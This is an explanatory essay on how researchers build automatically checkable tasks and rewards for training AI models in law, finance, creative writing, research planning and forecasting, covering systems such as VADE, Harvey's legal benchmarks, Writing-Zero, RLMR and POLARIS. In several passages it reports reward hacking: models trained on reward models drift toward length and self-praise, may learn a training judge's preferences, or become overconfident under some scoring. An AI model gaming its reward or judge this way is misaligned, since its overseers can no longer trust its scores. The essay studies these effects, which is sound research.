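Writing a rubric requires knowing what a good answer contains, and in law and finance, finding that out takes most of the effort. A builder can turn the bugs, fixes and tests in a software project's history into tasks almost automatically. Contracts, court rulings and company filings contain evidence but not answers, and a builder can't test a conclusion by running it, as they can with code.

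For example, operating income at Northrop Grumman, a defence company, fell by $329 million in the second quarter of 2026 although sales grew 5%. The company's business segments account for $61 million of the fall and a pension adjustment for $56 million. The largest part, $231 million, arose because a gain from selling a business had raised the year-earlier figure. Other items raised income by $19 million. All these numbers are public, but an analyst has to find them, put them on the same basis and decide what counts as the explanation. An analyst who looked only at the segments could miss most of the reasons for the fall, even with correct arithmetic.

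Task builders who wanted automatic checks have usually either narrowed such questions to multiple choice or a single number, or paid experts to write the answers. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *VADE*, describe a system that keeps the questions open-ended and uses language models to determine the answers.

### How VADE builds a task

An analyst may have to search hundreds of pages for the facts that matter, but someone with the right dozen passages in hand can work out the conclusion fairly quickly. VADE therefore fixes the evidence, checks the conclusion against it, and only then writes the question. Language-model agents do the work, and each sees only what its step needs:

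1. Find an analysis that the sources support. An agent proposes a conclusion worth reaching and the facts that must hold for it to follow.
2. Quote the evidence. An agent ties each fact to a passage, and a program confirms that the passage appears word for word in the source. The system drops the candidate if the sources don't settle on one answer.
3. Write the reference analysis. An agent works from the quotations to the conclusion and writes out every calculation, which a program then recomputes.
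4. Reproduce it. Another agent, the reproducer, gets the quotations and a neutral description of each output, but not the reference analysis. It derives every output itself and reports a gap if the evidence doesn't determine one.
5. Compare and repair. A comparing agent matches the two analyses item by item and reopens the sources. It traces each difference either to a fault in the task, which the system repairs, or to a slip by the reproducer, which starts again.
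6. Write the question. It states one objective, the period, and a date after which information doesn't count, without revealing the steps.
7. Write the scoring contract. This lists the values and judgements that an answer must contain, the errors that fail it outright, and the alternatives that a judge should accept.
8. Review the task. One agent sees only what the solver will see and judges whether the question has a single answer. Another sees everything and checks that the question, analysis and contract agree.

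Writing the question last helps because a model that starts with the question tends to ask for things the evidence can't supply. In 20 trials, an agent wrote the question first and then searched the sources for its answer. Fifteen trials produced an answer that seemed to pass, but five of those first needed corrections to details such as a threshold or a basis of comparison. When the agent wrote the question last, one in 20 needed such corrections.

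### A bank's loan-loss allowance

One VADE task concerns SouthState, an American bank. Banks set aside an allowance for loans that they expect borrowers not to repay, and SouthState's allowance grew by a third in six months. The task is to judge whether the increase shows that the bank's loans had become riskier.

| | December 2024 | June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans not from acquisitions | $29.40 billion | $31.37 billion | +6.7% |
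| Acquired loans, in good shape when bought | $3.64 billion | $12.49 billion | +244% |
| Acquired loans, already deteriorated when bought | $0.86 billion | $3.41 billion | +295% |
| All loans | $33.90 billion | $47.27 billion | +39.42% |
| Allowance (loans × coverage) | $465 million | $621 million | +33.48% |
| Coverage (allowance as a share of loans) | 1.3724% | 1.3139% | −0.0585 points |

Loans grew faster than the allowance, so the bank had set aside less for each dollar it had lent. If the bank had kept December's coverage, the June allowance would have been about $649 million, or $28 million more than it was. The rise in the allowance therefore doesn't show that the loans got worse.

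The rise doesn't show whether the loans got better or worse, because loans that had already deteriorated when the bank bought them went from 2.5% to 7.2% of the total. The reference answer is therefore "non-diagnostic".

The scoring contract lists eight required items and seven fatal errors. All six models that attempted the task reached the right conclusion but failed. Three attributed the larger allowance to the acquisitions, a stronger claim than the sources justify. The others got a figure wrong or missed the required precision. Across all the finance tasks, 85.9% of failed answers contained a fact or inference that the sources didn't support.

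Ordinary rubrics tend to encourage long answers with more wrong claims. The fatal errors in a VADE contract counter this, because an extra claim can only lower the score. But a reward that requires a perfect answer would give no training signal on the SouthState task, because every attempt failed. A trainer would have to reward the share of items met and subtract something for each fatal error, and nobody has yet tested this combination on these tasks.

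### Yield, cost and errors

For finance, Chen and colleagues collected 96,524 public files, mostly from the American securities regulator, and produced 1,000 tasks, about one for every 2.9 candidate tasks. In law, 871 candidates yielded 372 tasks. At least 76.7% of the finished tasks had needed repair, typically in two rounds. The most common fault was a mismatch between the question and the scoring rules, such as a required item that the question didn't ask for. OpenAI's engineers found the same fault in SWE-bench.

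The median task used 24.4 million tokens. At $15 per million, the compute price Erdil and colleagues used, it would cost $366, near the bottom of the $200–2,000 that labs usually pay for a task. The real cost is probably lower, since agents mostly reread text and providers charge less for reading than for writing. Switching to a cheaper model doesn't look easy yet. When a small open model, Qwen3.8-27B, redid the 81 model steps behind one task, 27 of its outputs were usable without changes, compared with 57 in the original run.

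Two people with finance backgrounds reviewed 186 finance tasks and found that 93.5% needed no substantive change. Nine of the 12 faulty tasks had unfair scoring, so the most common remaining error is rejecting a correct answer. A lawyer reviewed 50 law tasks and found one faulty. For comparison, Chen and colleagues had the same model write 50 finance tasks directly from the sources in a single session. Sixteen of those tasks had a defect in the answer, compared with four of 50 from the full system.

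The reproducer is useful mainly because it doesn't see the answer. The team took 133 defects that reproduction had exposed and gave the faulty versions to an inspecting agent, which could read the reference analysis. A second inspector then checked them with the first one's report. Together they identified 57% of the defects and missed 32% entirely. They missed 16 of the 28 defects in which the analysis was coherent but the same evidence also supported another reasonable answer. An inspector who reads a sound argument tends to accept it, while a reproducer may reach a different answer. Reproduction exposed defects in 16.2% of law candidates and 5.9% of finance candidates, perhaps because legal texts can more often be read in two ways.

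Agreement between two agents still doesn't prove that an answer is correct. In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 attempt tasks from banking, consulting and law ten times each. When all ten attempts gave the same value, that value was wrong 34% of the time by the benchmark's rubric. VADE's reproducer has an easier job because it starts from selected quotations, and the comparing agent goes back to the sources. But one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did most of the work at every stage, so the agent that wrote an analysis and the one that reproduced it could easily share a misreading. The reproducer also can't consider evidence outside the quotations it receives. In one of the question-first trials, it confirmed an answer although another public source supported a different one.

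### Training on the tasks

Chen and colleagues used 400 finance tasks for training and kept 75 for testing, with no source shared between the two sets. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to copy successful attempts at the training tasks. This is supervised learning, not reinforcement learning, so the model never learned from failed attempts.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 75 held-out VADE tasks | 6.7% | 21.3% |
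| Finance Agent Benchmark v2 | 29.6% | 51.9% |
| Finance Agent Benchmark v1 | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| BigFinanceBench | 14.0% | 22.0% |
| FrontierFinance | 0.0% | 4.0% |

The numbers of questions are small. The first row rises from 5 tasks to 16, and the second rises from 8 questions to 14 out of 27, which could be partly luck. The improvement on all four outside benchmarks is more convincing than any single row.

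Some of the attempts that the model copied were probably flawed. When people regraded 60 answers with the same scoring contracts, they failed 6 of the 30 that the model judges had passed. The experiment also lacks a copy of the model trained on tasks written in a single session, so it shows that VADE tasks are useful for training, but not that the elaborate checking made them more useful.

*DataPraxis* (Jia, Shi and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of comparison for data analysis. The system's agents explore a dataset, verify each finding and use it to ask a deeper question. It then removes the intermediate work, so a solver has to start from the raw files. The team trained two copies of a 27-billion-parameter model, each on 5,000 attempts by a stronger model, GLM-5.2. One copy learned from attempts at these new tasks and the other from attempts at tasks made with an earlier method. On DABStep,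 a benchmark of multi-step data analysis, the model scored 35.8 before this training, 46.2 after training on the earlier tasks and 55.1 after training on the new ones. GLM-5.2 scores 55.6. Imitating GLM-5.2 may stop helping at about that level, and reinforcement learning on the same tasks might go further.

*WorkGenesis* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of office work. The system finds real public files for an occupation, invents the surrounding documents, and writes a request and a rubric. An agent then attempts the task, and a model attributes each lost point to the agent, the task or the rubric. The system repairs the task and the rubric until the model attributes no lost points to either. Training on 20,000 such tasks, again by copying, raised a model's score on a benchmark of banking, consulting and legal work from 13.4% to 25.2%.

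This method examines only the criteria that the agent failed, so a criterion that passes bad work stays in the rubric. Also, if the model that assigns blame for failures can't work out why a hard criterion is right, it may weaken the criterion to match its own ability.

### Harvey's data rooms

Harvey, the legal software company, took a more expensive route. For its Legal Agent Benchmark, lawyers first broke real client matters into the tasks that a partner would give an associate. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 1,250 tasks with more than 75,000 expert-written criteria, or about 60 per task. In one task, the agent reviews the contracts of an invented software company that a buyer wants to acquire for $458 million. The files contain nine planted legal problems, with 57 criteria written about them. Mercor's *Harvey LAB*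 reports that the benchmark later had 1,749 tasks.

Planting the problems solves the difficulty of missing answers because the builder knows what there is to find. Pereyra (2026), in *Extending Legal Agent Bench to M&A Due Diligence*, does this with whole data rooms, the collections of documents that a seller opens to a buyer's lawyers. One invented room has more than 3,500 documents and about 45 million tokens. Some of its problems are plain, such as a major customer who may cancel if the company changes hands. Others involve missing information, such as proof that the company owns or leases its offices. The hardest can be found only by reading several documents together. However, the rubric gives no points for finding a real problem that the document generator created by accident.

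Harvey's *Post-Training RLM Agents for End-to-End M&A Diligence* reports a reinforcement learning run on these rooms, done with the company Baseten. The reward was the share of rubric criteria that a model judge found met. The model being trained planned the review and assigned the reading to other models, which were not trained. On 50 rooms kept out of training, the share of criteria met rose from 29.9% to 63.0%.

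The model mostly learned to be more thorough. The share of each room that reached some model rose from 62% to 96%, and the number of reading assignments rose by 64%. Before any training, giving seven models this way of dividing the work had raised their average from 23.3% to 62.4%. The trained model started out far weaker and ended at about that average. Harvey doesn't say whether the trained model also raised more false alarms, which a rubric built around planted problems could easily miss.

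### Expert labels as the answer key

Some professional judgements don't need a full analysis but are too hard to put into words. The investment firm Bridgewater and the AI company Thinking Machines worked on six of these, such as deciding whether a news article matters to a senior investor or where the boilerplate in an email begins. Bridgewater's investors labelled documents, and their labels became the answer key. In one example, an article about President Trump insisting on owning Greenland was irrelevant, while one about shares falling after he threatened new tariffs on China was relevant.

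Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, found that frontier models averaged about 50% accuracy when the prompt only stated the task. Expert-written instructions raised this to 74–78%, still short of the 80% that the investors wanted before they would trust a system. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 78.0%, barely above the 77.2% of Opus 4.6, which was released nearly four months earlier. The team reports that a model trained on the labels beat every frontier model they tested.

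Scoring this kind of work against labels is as easy as scoring an exam question. But the check measures agreement with Bridgewater's investors, not whether they were right to read one article and skip another. Another firm with a different strategy might need different labels for the same documents. Where a task has only two or three possible labels, lucky guesses also earn rewards, as they do on multiple-choice questions.

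### What stays uncheckable

VADE's agents reject candidate tasks that depend on private information, have no unique answer, or could end only in an unsupported claim about causes or the future. This makes the remaining tasks reliable but excludes much of the analysis that clients pay for. In one task about the insurer Travelers, the solver must work out how much of a quarter's improvement came from the underlying business, but may not infer whether the improvement will last, which is what an investor would want to know.

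Advocacy fails VADE's central test by design. Two good lawyers who start from the same record and argue for opposite sides should reach opposite conclusions, so failure to reproduce an argument is not evidence that it is weak. A checker can confirm that a brief's quotations are accurate, that the cases it cites exist and that it addresses the rulings against it, but not that it would persuade a judge. Winning the case is also a poor reward, because the facts may have decided it and nobody can rerun the trial with a different brief.

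Negotiation is partly checkable. Pinkston (2026), in *Harvey Expands Legal Agent Benchmark to Contract Negotiation*, reports that Harvey added 500 tasks on drafting, reviewing and negotiating contracts in June 2026. A rubric can test whether an edited clause protects the client's stated position, but it can't easily test whether a concession was worth making, because that depends on what the other side would have accepted. A simulated opponent would allow unlimited practice and produce a score, such as the final price, but the model might learn that opponent's habits instead of how to negotiate.

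The importance of a finding also varies with the deal. As Pereyra points out, a clause that lets a customer leave after a takeover could stop one acquisition and be only a minor problem in another. Rubric writers can decide how much each finding matters in a single invented deal, and a model that trains on many such deals may learn their judgments. A builder can measure whether experienced lawyers share those judgments by having several of them rank the same findings.

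Legal analysis is harder to check when the law is unsettled. One planted problem in Harvey's data rooms concerns open-source licences that might force the company to reveal its own code. Finding it requires a view on how current copyright law applies, so a rubric that contains one finding adopts one lawyer's view. A fairer rubric would give credit for stating that the courts haven't decided, setting out the arguments on each side, and estimating the loss under each, but it would not reward judgement about which side will win. If a court eventually rules, its decision can serve as the stored answer, but by then no client needs the prediction.

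## Writing, research judgement and strategy

Legal and financial analysis at least starts from documents that settle part of the answer. In these fields, nothing settles which of two short stories is better, it can take years to learn whether a research direction was a good one, and a company can follow only one strategy at a time, so its results can't be compared with those of the alternatives. Trainers therefore have to reward a proxy for quality, and the model improves only to the extent that the proxy matches real quality.

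### Learning to write from comparisons

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that a judge can compare two pieces of writing more reliably than it can score one. From about 200,000 recorded preferences between pairs of responses, 30,000 of them about writing, the Alibaba team kept the roughly 10,000 writing pairs with the clearest winner. For each pair, the judge wrote principles that suited the task, criticised both responses and scored each from 0 to 10. In training, it earned a reward when the preferred response got the higher score. The judge therefore learned by RLVR, with the recorded preferences as the answer key.

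The judge then supplied the reward for a writing model. As in the pairwise rubrics the team developed later, it compared each of the other attempts in a group with a reference picked at random from the same group. An attempt got +1 if it won and −1 if it didn't. A group of 16 attempts took 15 comparisons, instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. If the reference was so good or so bad that nearly every comparison went the same way, the software dropped the group.

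The judge was not very accurate. On a test of creative and cultural writing, it picked the preferred response 57.5% of the time, when a coin would manage 50%. A conventional reward model, which gives each response one number, managed 64.7%. But the less accurate judge trained the better writer, at least on the company's own test:

| Reward used in training | WritingBench (public test) | Company's own test |
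|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Conventional reward model | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Pairwise judge | 8.29 | 3.84 |

Some responses turned into gibberish during training with the conventional reward model, yet the model trained this way got the highest WritingBench score. Its responses were 45% longer than those of the model trained with the pairwise judge and contained seven times as much text explaining how well they met the request.

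This is probably because systematic errors do more harm in training than random ones. The reward model makes fewer mistakes than the pairwise judge, but its mistakes seem to favour length and self-praise, which a model can easily produce.

Human raters saw a smaller difference between the two rewards. The team also trained a model that already wrote well, once with each reward, and raters compared 166 pairs of responses. They preferred the pairwise version in 28 cases and the conventional one in 18, a gap that could easily be chance, and called the other 120 equal. They more clearly preferred the pairwise version to the model before this training, by 47 to 13.

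Jia and colleagues stopped training the judge for their later pairwise rubrics. They argued that a judge trained on preferences can learn shortcuts from its data and lose some of its general ability to evaluate.

### Combining taste with rules

Many writing requests include requirements that a checker can test, such as a word limit or a required opening line. *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines a score for meeting these requirements with a score for taste. To score the requirements, a language model turns the request into a checklist and passes a response only if it meets every item. The taste score comes from a reward model trained on 200,000 human-labelled pairs.

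Simply averaging the two scores can still favour a beautiful response that breaks a rule. RLMR instead deducts enough from every rule-breaker to put the best of them below the group's average. The deduction is

δ = (n·v + n·γ − S) / (n − k),

where n is the number of attempts, k the number that break a rule, v the highest taste score among those, S the sum of all taste scores and γ the gap that the trainer wants below the average.

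Suppose three attempts score 9, 8 and 2 for taste, and the one that scores 8 exceeds the word limit. The average is 6.3, so without a deduction training would reinforce the overlong attempt. With γ = 1, the deduction is (24 + 3 − 19)/2 = 4. The scores become 9, 4 and 2, and the average falls to 5, which puts the overlong attempt 1 below average. The dull attempt that scored 2 obeyed the rules but is 3 below average, so training still discourages it more than the overlong one. The formula has no solution when every attempt breaks a rule, and the software drops those groups.

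The team trained Qwen2.5-32B on 8,739 writing requests with each kind of reward. ComplexBench and IFEval test whether a model follows instructions.

| Reward | WritingBench | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.14 | 74.8% | 83.4% |
| Taste only | 7.05 | 68.4% | 80.4% |
| Rules only | 5.73 | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Average of the two | 7.13 | 73.9% | 84.0% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 79.0% | 86.7% |

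When taste was the only reward, the model's responses grew to more than 1,400 tokens on average, which partly explains why it followed instructions less well. Its writing got worse when rules were the only reward.

The human evaluation is harder to interpret. The abstract reports a 72.75% win rate, but in the detailed results raters preferred RLMR to taste-only training in 45.5% of 200 cases and to the simple average in 33.5%. The rest were ties or losses, so the 33.5% alone doesn't show that RLMR beat the simple average more often than it lost to it.

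Liao and colleagues also say that partly meeting the rules is as bad as ignoring them, but one of their examples casts doubt on that. In it, a doctor asks for a reply to a patient's thank-you letter, and the reply must begin and end with specified sentences. A warm reply without the required opening got 3 points, more than the 2 given to a formulaic reply with both sentences.

### Story models in 2026

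Two projects from 2026 brought more human expertise into the reward. In *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026), professional screenwriters chose the better story in each of more than 4,000 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged each pair twice, once in each order, and explained its verdicts. Both verdicts matched the screenwriter's choice on only about 1,400 pairs, roughly a third. The explanations for those pairs became worked examples for a new judge, which practised on the remaining pairs and on others where several language models agreed.

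The finished judge agreed with the screenwriters on 68.3% of 500 new pairs, against 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 54.1% for a conventional reward model. The team used it to train a 72-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on about 30 billion extra tokens of story text. Human judges preferred this model's stories on 59.1% of 300 prompts and Gemini 2.5 Pro's on 25.4%. The better judge seems to have helped, because the model also won 62.7% of comparisons with a version that differed only in being trained with the conventional reward model.

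*POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) shows that such training can be cheap. The team trained Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, on 1,388 prompts derived from published short stories. The run took two days on four graphics processors and cost just under $500. Gemini 3 Flash acted as the judge, adding points for six qualities, such as pacing and character, and deducting them for ten kinds of fault.

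Each group contained five attempts by the model and the published story, and the judge scored all six. Without the published story, the model's attempts might become so alike that their scores no longer provide a training signal. The software left the published story out of the group's average, so the model's attempts were compared only with one another, but it reinforced the story's words with a reduced weight.

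With GPT-5.4 as a separate judge, the model's score rose from 18.5 to 52.1, compared with 68.7 for the published stories. The same training without the human stories reached 49.7, but each version was run only once, so the 2.4-point difference may be noise. The difference was larger on requests for 8,000 to 12,000 words, longer than any story in training, where the model scored 44.1 with the human stories and 37.7 without them. Training the model simply to copy the published stories lowered its score to −60.6.

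### The style that judges like

GPT-5.4 gave its own stories 72.4, higher than it gave the published ones. Gemini 3 Flash also ranked GPT-5.4 above the human authors, so a judge's bias toward its own work can't fully explain the result.

Gemini 3 Flash rated all the models by comparing their stories in pairs. The table converts the resulting Elo ratings to expected win rates on the usual scale and compares them with the verdicts of two human readers, who didn't know which model had written each story.

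| POLARIS model against | Expected from Gemini 3 Flash's ratings | Human readers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, its starting model | 87% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, a larger model | 68% | 51.2% |

Rajendhran and colleagues point out that Gemini 3 Flash ranked its own stories below their model's, so it wasn't favouring itself. But Gemini 3 Flash was also the judge used to train the model, which could learn to match its preferences over 160 training steps. The human evaluation used only 60 prompts, from a different source, and the two readers agreed only weakly (kappa 0.364). Noisy verdicts pull a win rate towards 50%, which could account for part of the gap.

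The readers' comments suggest that a difference in taste accounts for some of it. They praised the trained model's voice and atmosphere but found the prose heavy, full of jargon and sometimes contradictory. One reader complained of getting no sense of the place in a story where a hacker narrates a first date as a network connection. Models trained on the positive qualities alone had written purple prose, so the team had added a deduction for overwrought language, but it evidently didn't remove the habit.

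Other tests show similar differences between model judges and readers. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people and a model judge rated stories by human and AI authors on 11 aspects of creativity, without being told who wrote each one. The judge's scores differed significantly from people's on all 11, and it favoured the AI stories. On some aspects it gave every AI story the same score, even though several models had written them, and identical scores give no training signal.

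*Beyond Correctness* (2025) measured how often 14 language models agreed with people about which of two pieces of writing was better. The language models agreed 53.9% of the time on average, and specialised reward models 58.2%. The pairs were designed to be hard to judge. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), which reuses some of them, reports that both pieces in each pair are free of errors and similar in length, and that 11 professional evaluators had eight hours of training before they scored the writing for creativity, style and emotional effect.

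The average also hides large differences between genres. OpenAI's o3 agreed with people on 72.0% of poetry pairs but only 21.7% of script pairs. A judge that disagrees with people that often would train a model to write scripts people like less. Trainers should therefore test a judge on each genre before using it.

One suspected cause of bad taste in model judges is that they prefer text they find easy to predict. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that post-training made models' own writing more predictable but barely changed how they judged. When they chose the better of two stories, no model's preference for the more predictable one grew by as much as one percentage point.

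The wording of the question mattered more. When asked which story was more *creative*, every trained judge failed a basic competence check that the untrained versions had passed. A trainer who wants original stories may therefore do worse by asking the judge directly about creativity.

### Whose taste counts

Some researchers think judges will improve along with models. Motwani and colleagues argue that a model can learn from its own judgements because recognising a good story is easier than writing one. They had a model write several stories and pick the best by comparing them in pairs. GPT-5.2 preferred that pick to a single attempt, and the preference was stronger when the model wrote more stories or was larger.

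The benefit of training on such verdicts also grew with model size. Trained models beat their starting versions 54.6% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters and 75.2% at 14 billion. If this continues, the best models would gain the most, without any new human labels.

GPT-5.2 stands in for the truth in those measurements, however, and other judges were less impressed. On a benchmark where judges score stories against a rubric, DeepSeek V3.2 raised its score for the trained 4-billion-parameter model from 51.2 to 58.1, while Claude 4.5 Opus lowered its score from 40.8 to 40.0. (Claude did prefer the trained model in 59.2% of direct comparisons.)

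The opposing view is that a judge has no single taste to learn. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), 28 writers with graduate training in fiction and three language models imitated 50 acclaimed authors. When the models worked only from instructions and examples, expert readers preferred the human version 82.7% of the time, while lay readers preferred the AI version. After the models trained on an author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI version 62% of the time.

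This result supports both sides. Expert taste is learnable, since copying the right books was enough to reverse the experts' preference. Copying worked very badly for Rajendhran and colleagues' model, perhaps because they used stories by 431 authors instead of one author's complete works. But experts and lay readers wanted different things from the same texts, and a more accurate judge can't satisfy both.

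Every project has to choose whose taste to reward, and its data usually determine the choice. Li and colleagues used screenwriters, and Rajendhran and colleagues used published anthologies. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) takes its 25,000 human stories from Reddit, a discussion site, and selects them by users' votes. The best judge agreed with screenwriters 68.3% of the time, which leaves room for improvement, and better judges can probably make a model good at pleasing a chosen audience. None of these methods can reward a kind of writing that its chosen readers don't yet like.

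### Proxies for research judgement

Trainers can already reward a model for running an experiment correctly. Rewarding it for choosing a worthwhile experiment is harder, because the choice can only be judged years later, and the outcome depends partly on who did the work. Trainers can use several substitutes, but each measures something slightly different from good judgement.

**Rubrics from published papers.** A task builder takes a published paper, states its goal without its method, and turns the decisions that made the work succeed into criteria for grading a research plan. Motwani and colleagues note that other researchers already train planning models with rubric rewards, but see a weakness in using one final score to sum up many decisions.

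They suggest training in stages. The model would first practise only the opening step, such as collecting sources, and the judge would compare only the results of that step. Later steps and their criteria would then be added, while the earlier criteria stayed in the reward. They haven't tested this yet. Staged training could show more precisely where a plan went wrong, but plans would still score higher for resembling the paper's approach, so a better approach that the paper missed would lose marks.

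A builder can train a model on past papers to predict review scores or citation counts, then use its predictions to reward another model for new research ideas. The reward is immediate, but it is based on old data. In 2026, five-year citation counts exist only for papers from 2021 or earlier, and much of what AI researchers worked on then is now out of date. Popular topics also attract more citations, so a model could raise its score by proposing whatever is popular. The data covers only questions that someone pursued and published, so it contains no outcomes for ideas that everyone wrongly ignored.

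**Replicating known results** comes closest to a real check, because the expected outcome is in the original paper. The experiment with 14 requirements for reproducing the debate paper worked this way. But replication tests only the work done after the question is chosen, so a model could become excellent at it without learning which results were worth having.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, and said that people still set the company's research priorities. The statement describes how the company works and doesn't measure what its models could do, but a company with a reliable automatic judge of research directions would have a strong reason to use it.

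Better proxies could plausibly be enough. People usually judge a model's research ideas as either usable or not, so several generations of models could improve steadily and still fail every time, as the early models did in the 14-requirement experiment. If research ideas are improving in the same way, a graded proxy could provide a training signal today.

The counterargument is that someone has to know which partial score points towards good research. Even peer reviewers often can't tell which idea in a new research direction will matter, and a model trained to raise its reviewer scores may end up producing well-presented but conventional proposals.

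A lab could test a proxy by scoring its own proposals from several years ago and checking whether the scores predict which projects turned out to be valuable. The test would be misleading if the scoring model's training data included the results. The same problem arises on a much larger scale when trainers use past events to teach forecasting.

### Forecasting as practice for strategy

A strategy may take years to succeed or fail, but it depends on many smaller predictions, some of which prove true or false within weeks. A trainer can therefore reward a model for accurate forecasts. The outcome shows whether each forecast was right, so nobody has to write an answer key or judge the reasoning.

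A language model can use a news report to write a forecasting question that someone could have asked before the event, such as "Will the central bank cut its main interest rate by 31 March?" Each question needs an exact deadline and a named source for the answer. The forecasting model then answers with a probability.

The usual way to score the answer is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If a model gives a 70% chance that the bank will cut its rate, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the bank cuts it and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't.

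This score, where lower is better, rewards honest forecasts. If the true chance is 70%, a forecast of 70% scores 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 on average. A forecast of 100% would average 0.30, and a forecast of 50% would always score 0.25.

The training method can undo this advantage. Take an event with a true chance of 30% and two attempts, one forecasting 10% and the other 30%:

| Outcome | Chance | Score of the 10% forecast | Score of the 30% forecast |
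|---|---|---|---|
| Event doesn't happen | 70% | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Event happens | 30% | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Average | | 0.25 | 0.21 |

The 30% forecast is better on average because its score is much better when the event happens. Standard GRPO, however, divides each attempt's advantage by the spread of scores in the group. With two attempts, the higher-scoring one always gets +1 and the other −1, however small the gap. The 10% forecast scores higher 70% of the time, so its average advantage is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, and training pushes the model towards overconfidence. Without the division, its average advantage is −0.02, and training favours the honest 30% forecast. Leaving out the division matters much more here than in mathematics, where a correct answer always gets the same score.

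One resolved question also gives little evidence of a forecast's quality, because an unjustified forecast of 90% scores well if the unlikely event happens. Trainers therefore need many questions about unrelated events, since a thousand questions about the same election would mostly be settled by one outcome.

### Keeping the answers out

Questions about past events are plentiful and resolve immediately, but the model may already know what happened. Leaks can come from several places, and a builder has to block each one:

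- The model may have read about the event in pretraining, so the question should concern events after its training data ends.
- A search tool may return later articles, so the model should search only a stored collection of documents from before the question's date. Web pages that keep an old date after an update also need checking.
- The question may give away the answer. Nobody asks whether a particular minister will resign on a particular Tuesday unless something happened, so a question written from a news report can be far more likely to end in "yes" than one written beforehand.

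A simple test is to ask the model for forecasts without giving it any documents. If they are much more accurate than forecasts based only on how often similar events happened in the past, the model probably remembers the answers or can guess them from the wording of the questions. The safest evaluation uses questions about events that haven't happened yet, but it can't be scored until the outcomes are known.

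When a model is compared with human forecasters, both must answer the same questions on the same day, since a forecast made a week later can use a week's more news. Scores from different question sets aren't comparable. A forecaster who knew the exact probabilities would average a Brier score of 0.25 on coin tosses and about 0.05 on events with a 5% chance, so a low score may only mean that the questions were easy. It is also hard to decide whether the fairest comparison is with an individual or a group, because a group's average forecast is often better than a typical member's.

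### What a forecast leaves out

Suppose an airline is deciding whether to cut its fares. A well-trained forecasting model could estimate fuel prices, passenger numbers and the chance that a rival will cut fares too. Those estimates would not determine whether the airline should prefer profit this year or a larger market share in five years. That is a choice of goal, and no later event shows that it was correct.

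The rival's behaviour also depends on what the airline does. A builder could ask "If we cut fares in May, will the rival follow within a month?", but the answer can be checked only if the airline cuts its fares. Past fare cuts help a little, but airlines chose when to make them, often when they expected rivals not to respond. Unlike the weather or the economy, an opponent may also work out the model's habits and exploit them.

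People who think proxies will suffice can argue that strategy consists mostly of smaller skills. A model could learn to estimate consequences from forecasting, and to deal with opponents from simulated markets and negotiations, which can be repeated as often as needed. With a person supplying the goal, the model would not need a reward for strategy as a whole.

It is hard to find out whether the parts together make a good strategy. Suppose one strategist makes the right decision 60% of the time and another 50%. Telling them apart with reasonable confidence takes around 100 decisions, because chance alone would move a success rate by about five points either way over that many. An executive who makes five major decisions a year would need 20 years, during which the market would change. A simulator gives results much faster, but, as with simulated negotiations, it tests a strategy only against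 a simulated rival.

Forecasting is still the most promising substitute in this section for the part of the job it covers, because forecasts are checked against real outcomes rather than by a judge the model could flatter. More data and better scoring should improve a model's estimates of what will happen, but training it to choose goals and judge untried alternatives will still require another source of feedback.

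## Testing whether reinforcement learning makes abilities uneven

### What Wei and Karpathy predicted

Wei expects a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much smarter at tasks that are easy to check. In July 2025 he predicted that any solvable problem with all five of his properties would be solved in the next few years. According to Karpathy, AI is already advancing quickly on checkable work, possibly past the best experts, but lags on creative and strategic work and on tasks that combine real-world knowledge, context and common sense.

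The forecast is that reinforcement learning causes models to improve more on checkable tasks than on uncheckable ones that people find equally hard. Uneven abilities alone wouldn't confirm this, because models were uneven before anyone trained them with automatic checks, as GPT-4's chess shows.

The claim would gain support if the gap between matched tasks grew during reinforcement learning. It would fail if performance on both kinds of task improved about equally, or if the gap disappeared among fields on which labs had spent similar amounts. Neither Wei nor Karpathy says how large the gap should be, so testers should set a minimum in advance, such as 10 percentage points, because otherwise almost any result could count as a lag.

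### A test that could fail

A fair test would take seven steps:

1. Draw the tasks from lists of what people do at work. Existing benchmarks won't do, because people mostly build benchmarks for work they can score.
2. Have people who haven't seen any model's scores rate how checkable each task is. A rater who knows that models are good at a task may decide that it must be checkable.
3. Match the tasks by human difficulty, for example by how long a competent professional takes and how often colleagues accept the result.
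4. Have people grade all the outputs without knowing which model wrote them, even where a program could do it. Otherwise the two groups of tasks would differ in their grading as well as in their checkability.
5. Give every generation of models the same tools and a large computing budget. The larger budgets that McFadyen and colleagues allowed added about 12 points on average to FrontierMath scores, but only 0.3 to SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench scores.
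6. Test each model before and after its reinforcement learning stage, to separate the effect of that stage from the effect of pretraining.
7. Estimate what labs spent on each field before looking at the scores.

Labs keep the information for the last two steps private, but outside researchers could run a smaller version of the test. Xiaomi released training environments, training software and a 9-billion-parameter model alongside *MiMo-V2.6*. Researchers could train identical copies of a small model on different fields, using the same amount of computing for each, so that a lab's commercial priorities don't affect how much attention each field gets. The result might not hold for much larger models.

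### A worked example with invented scores

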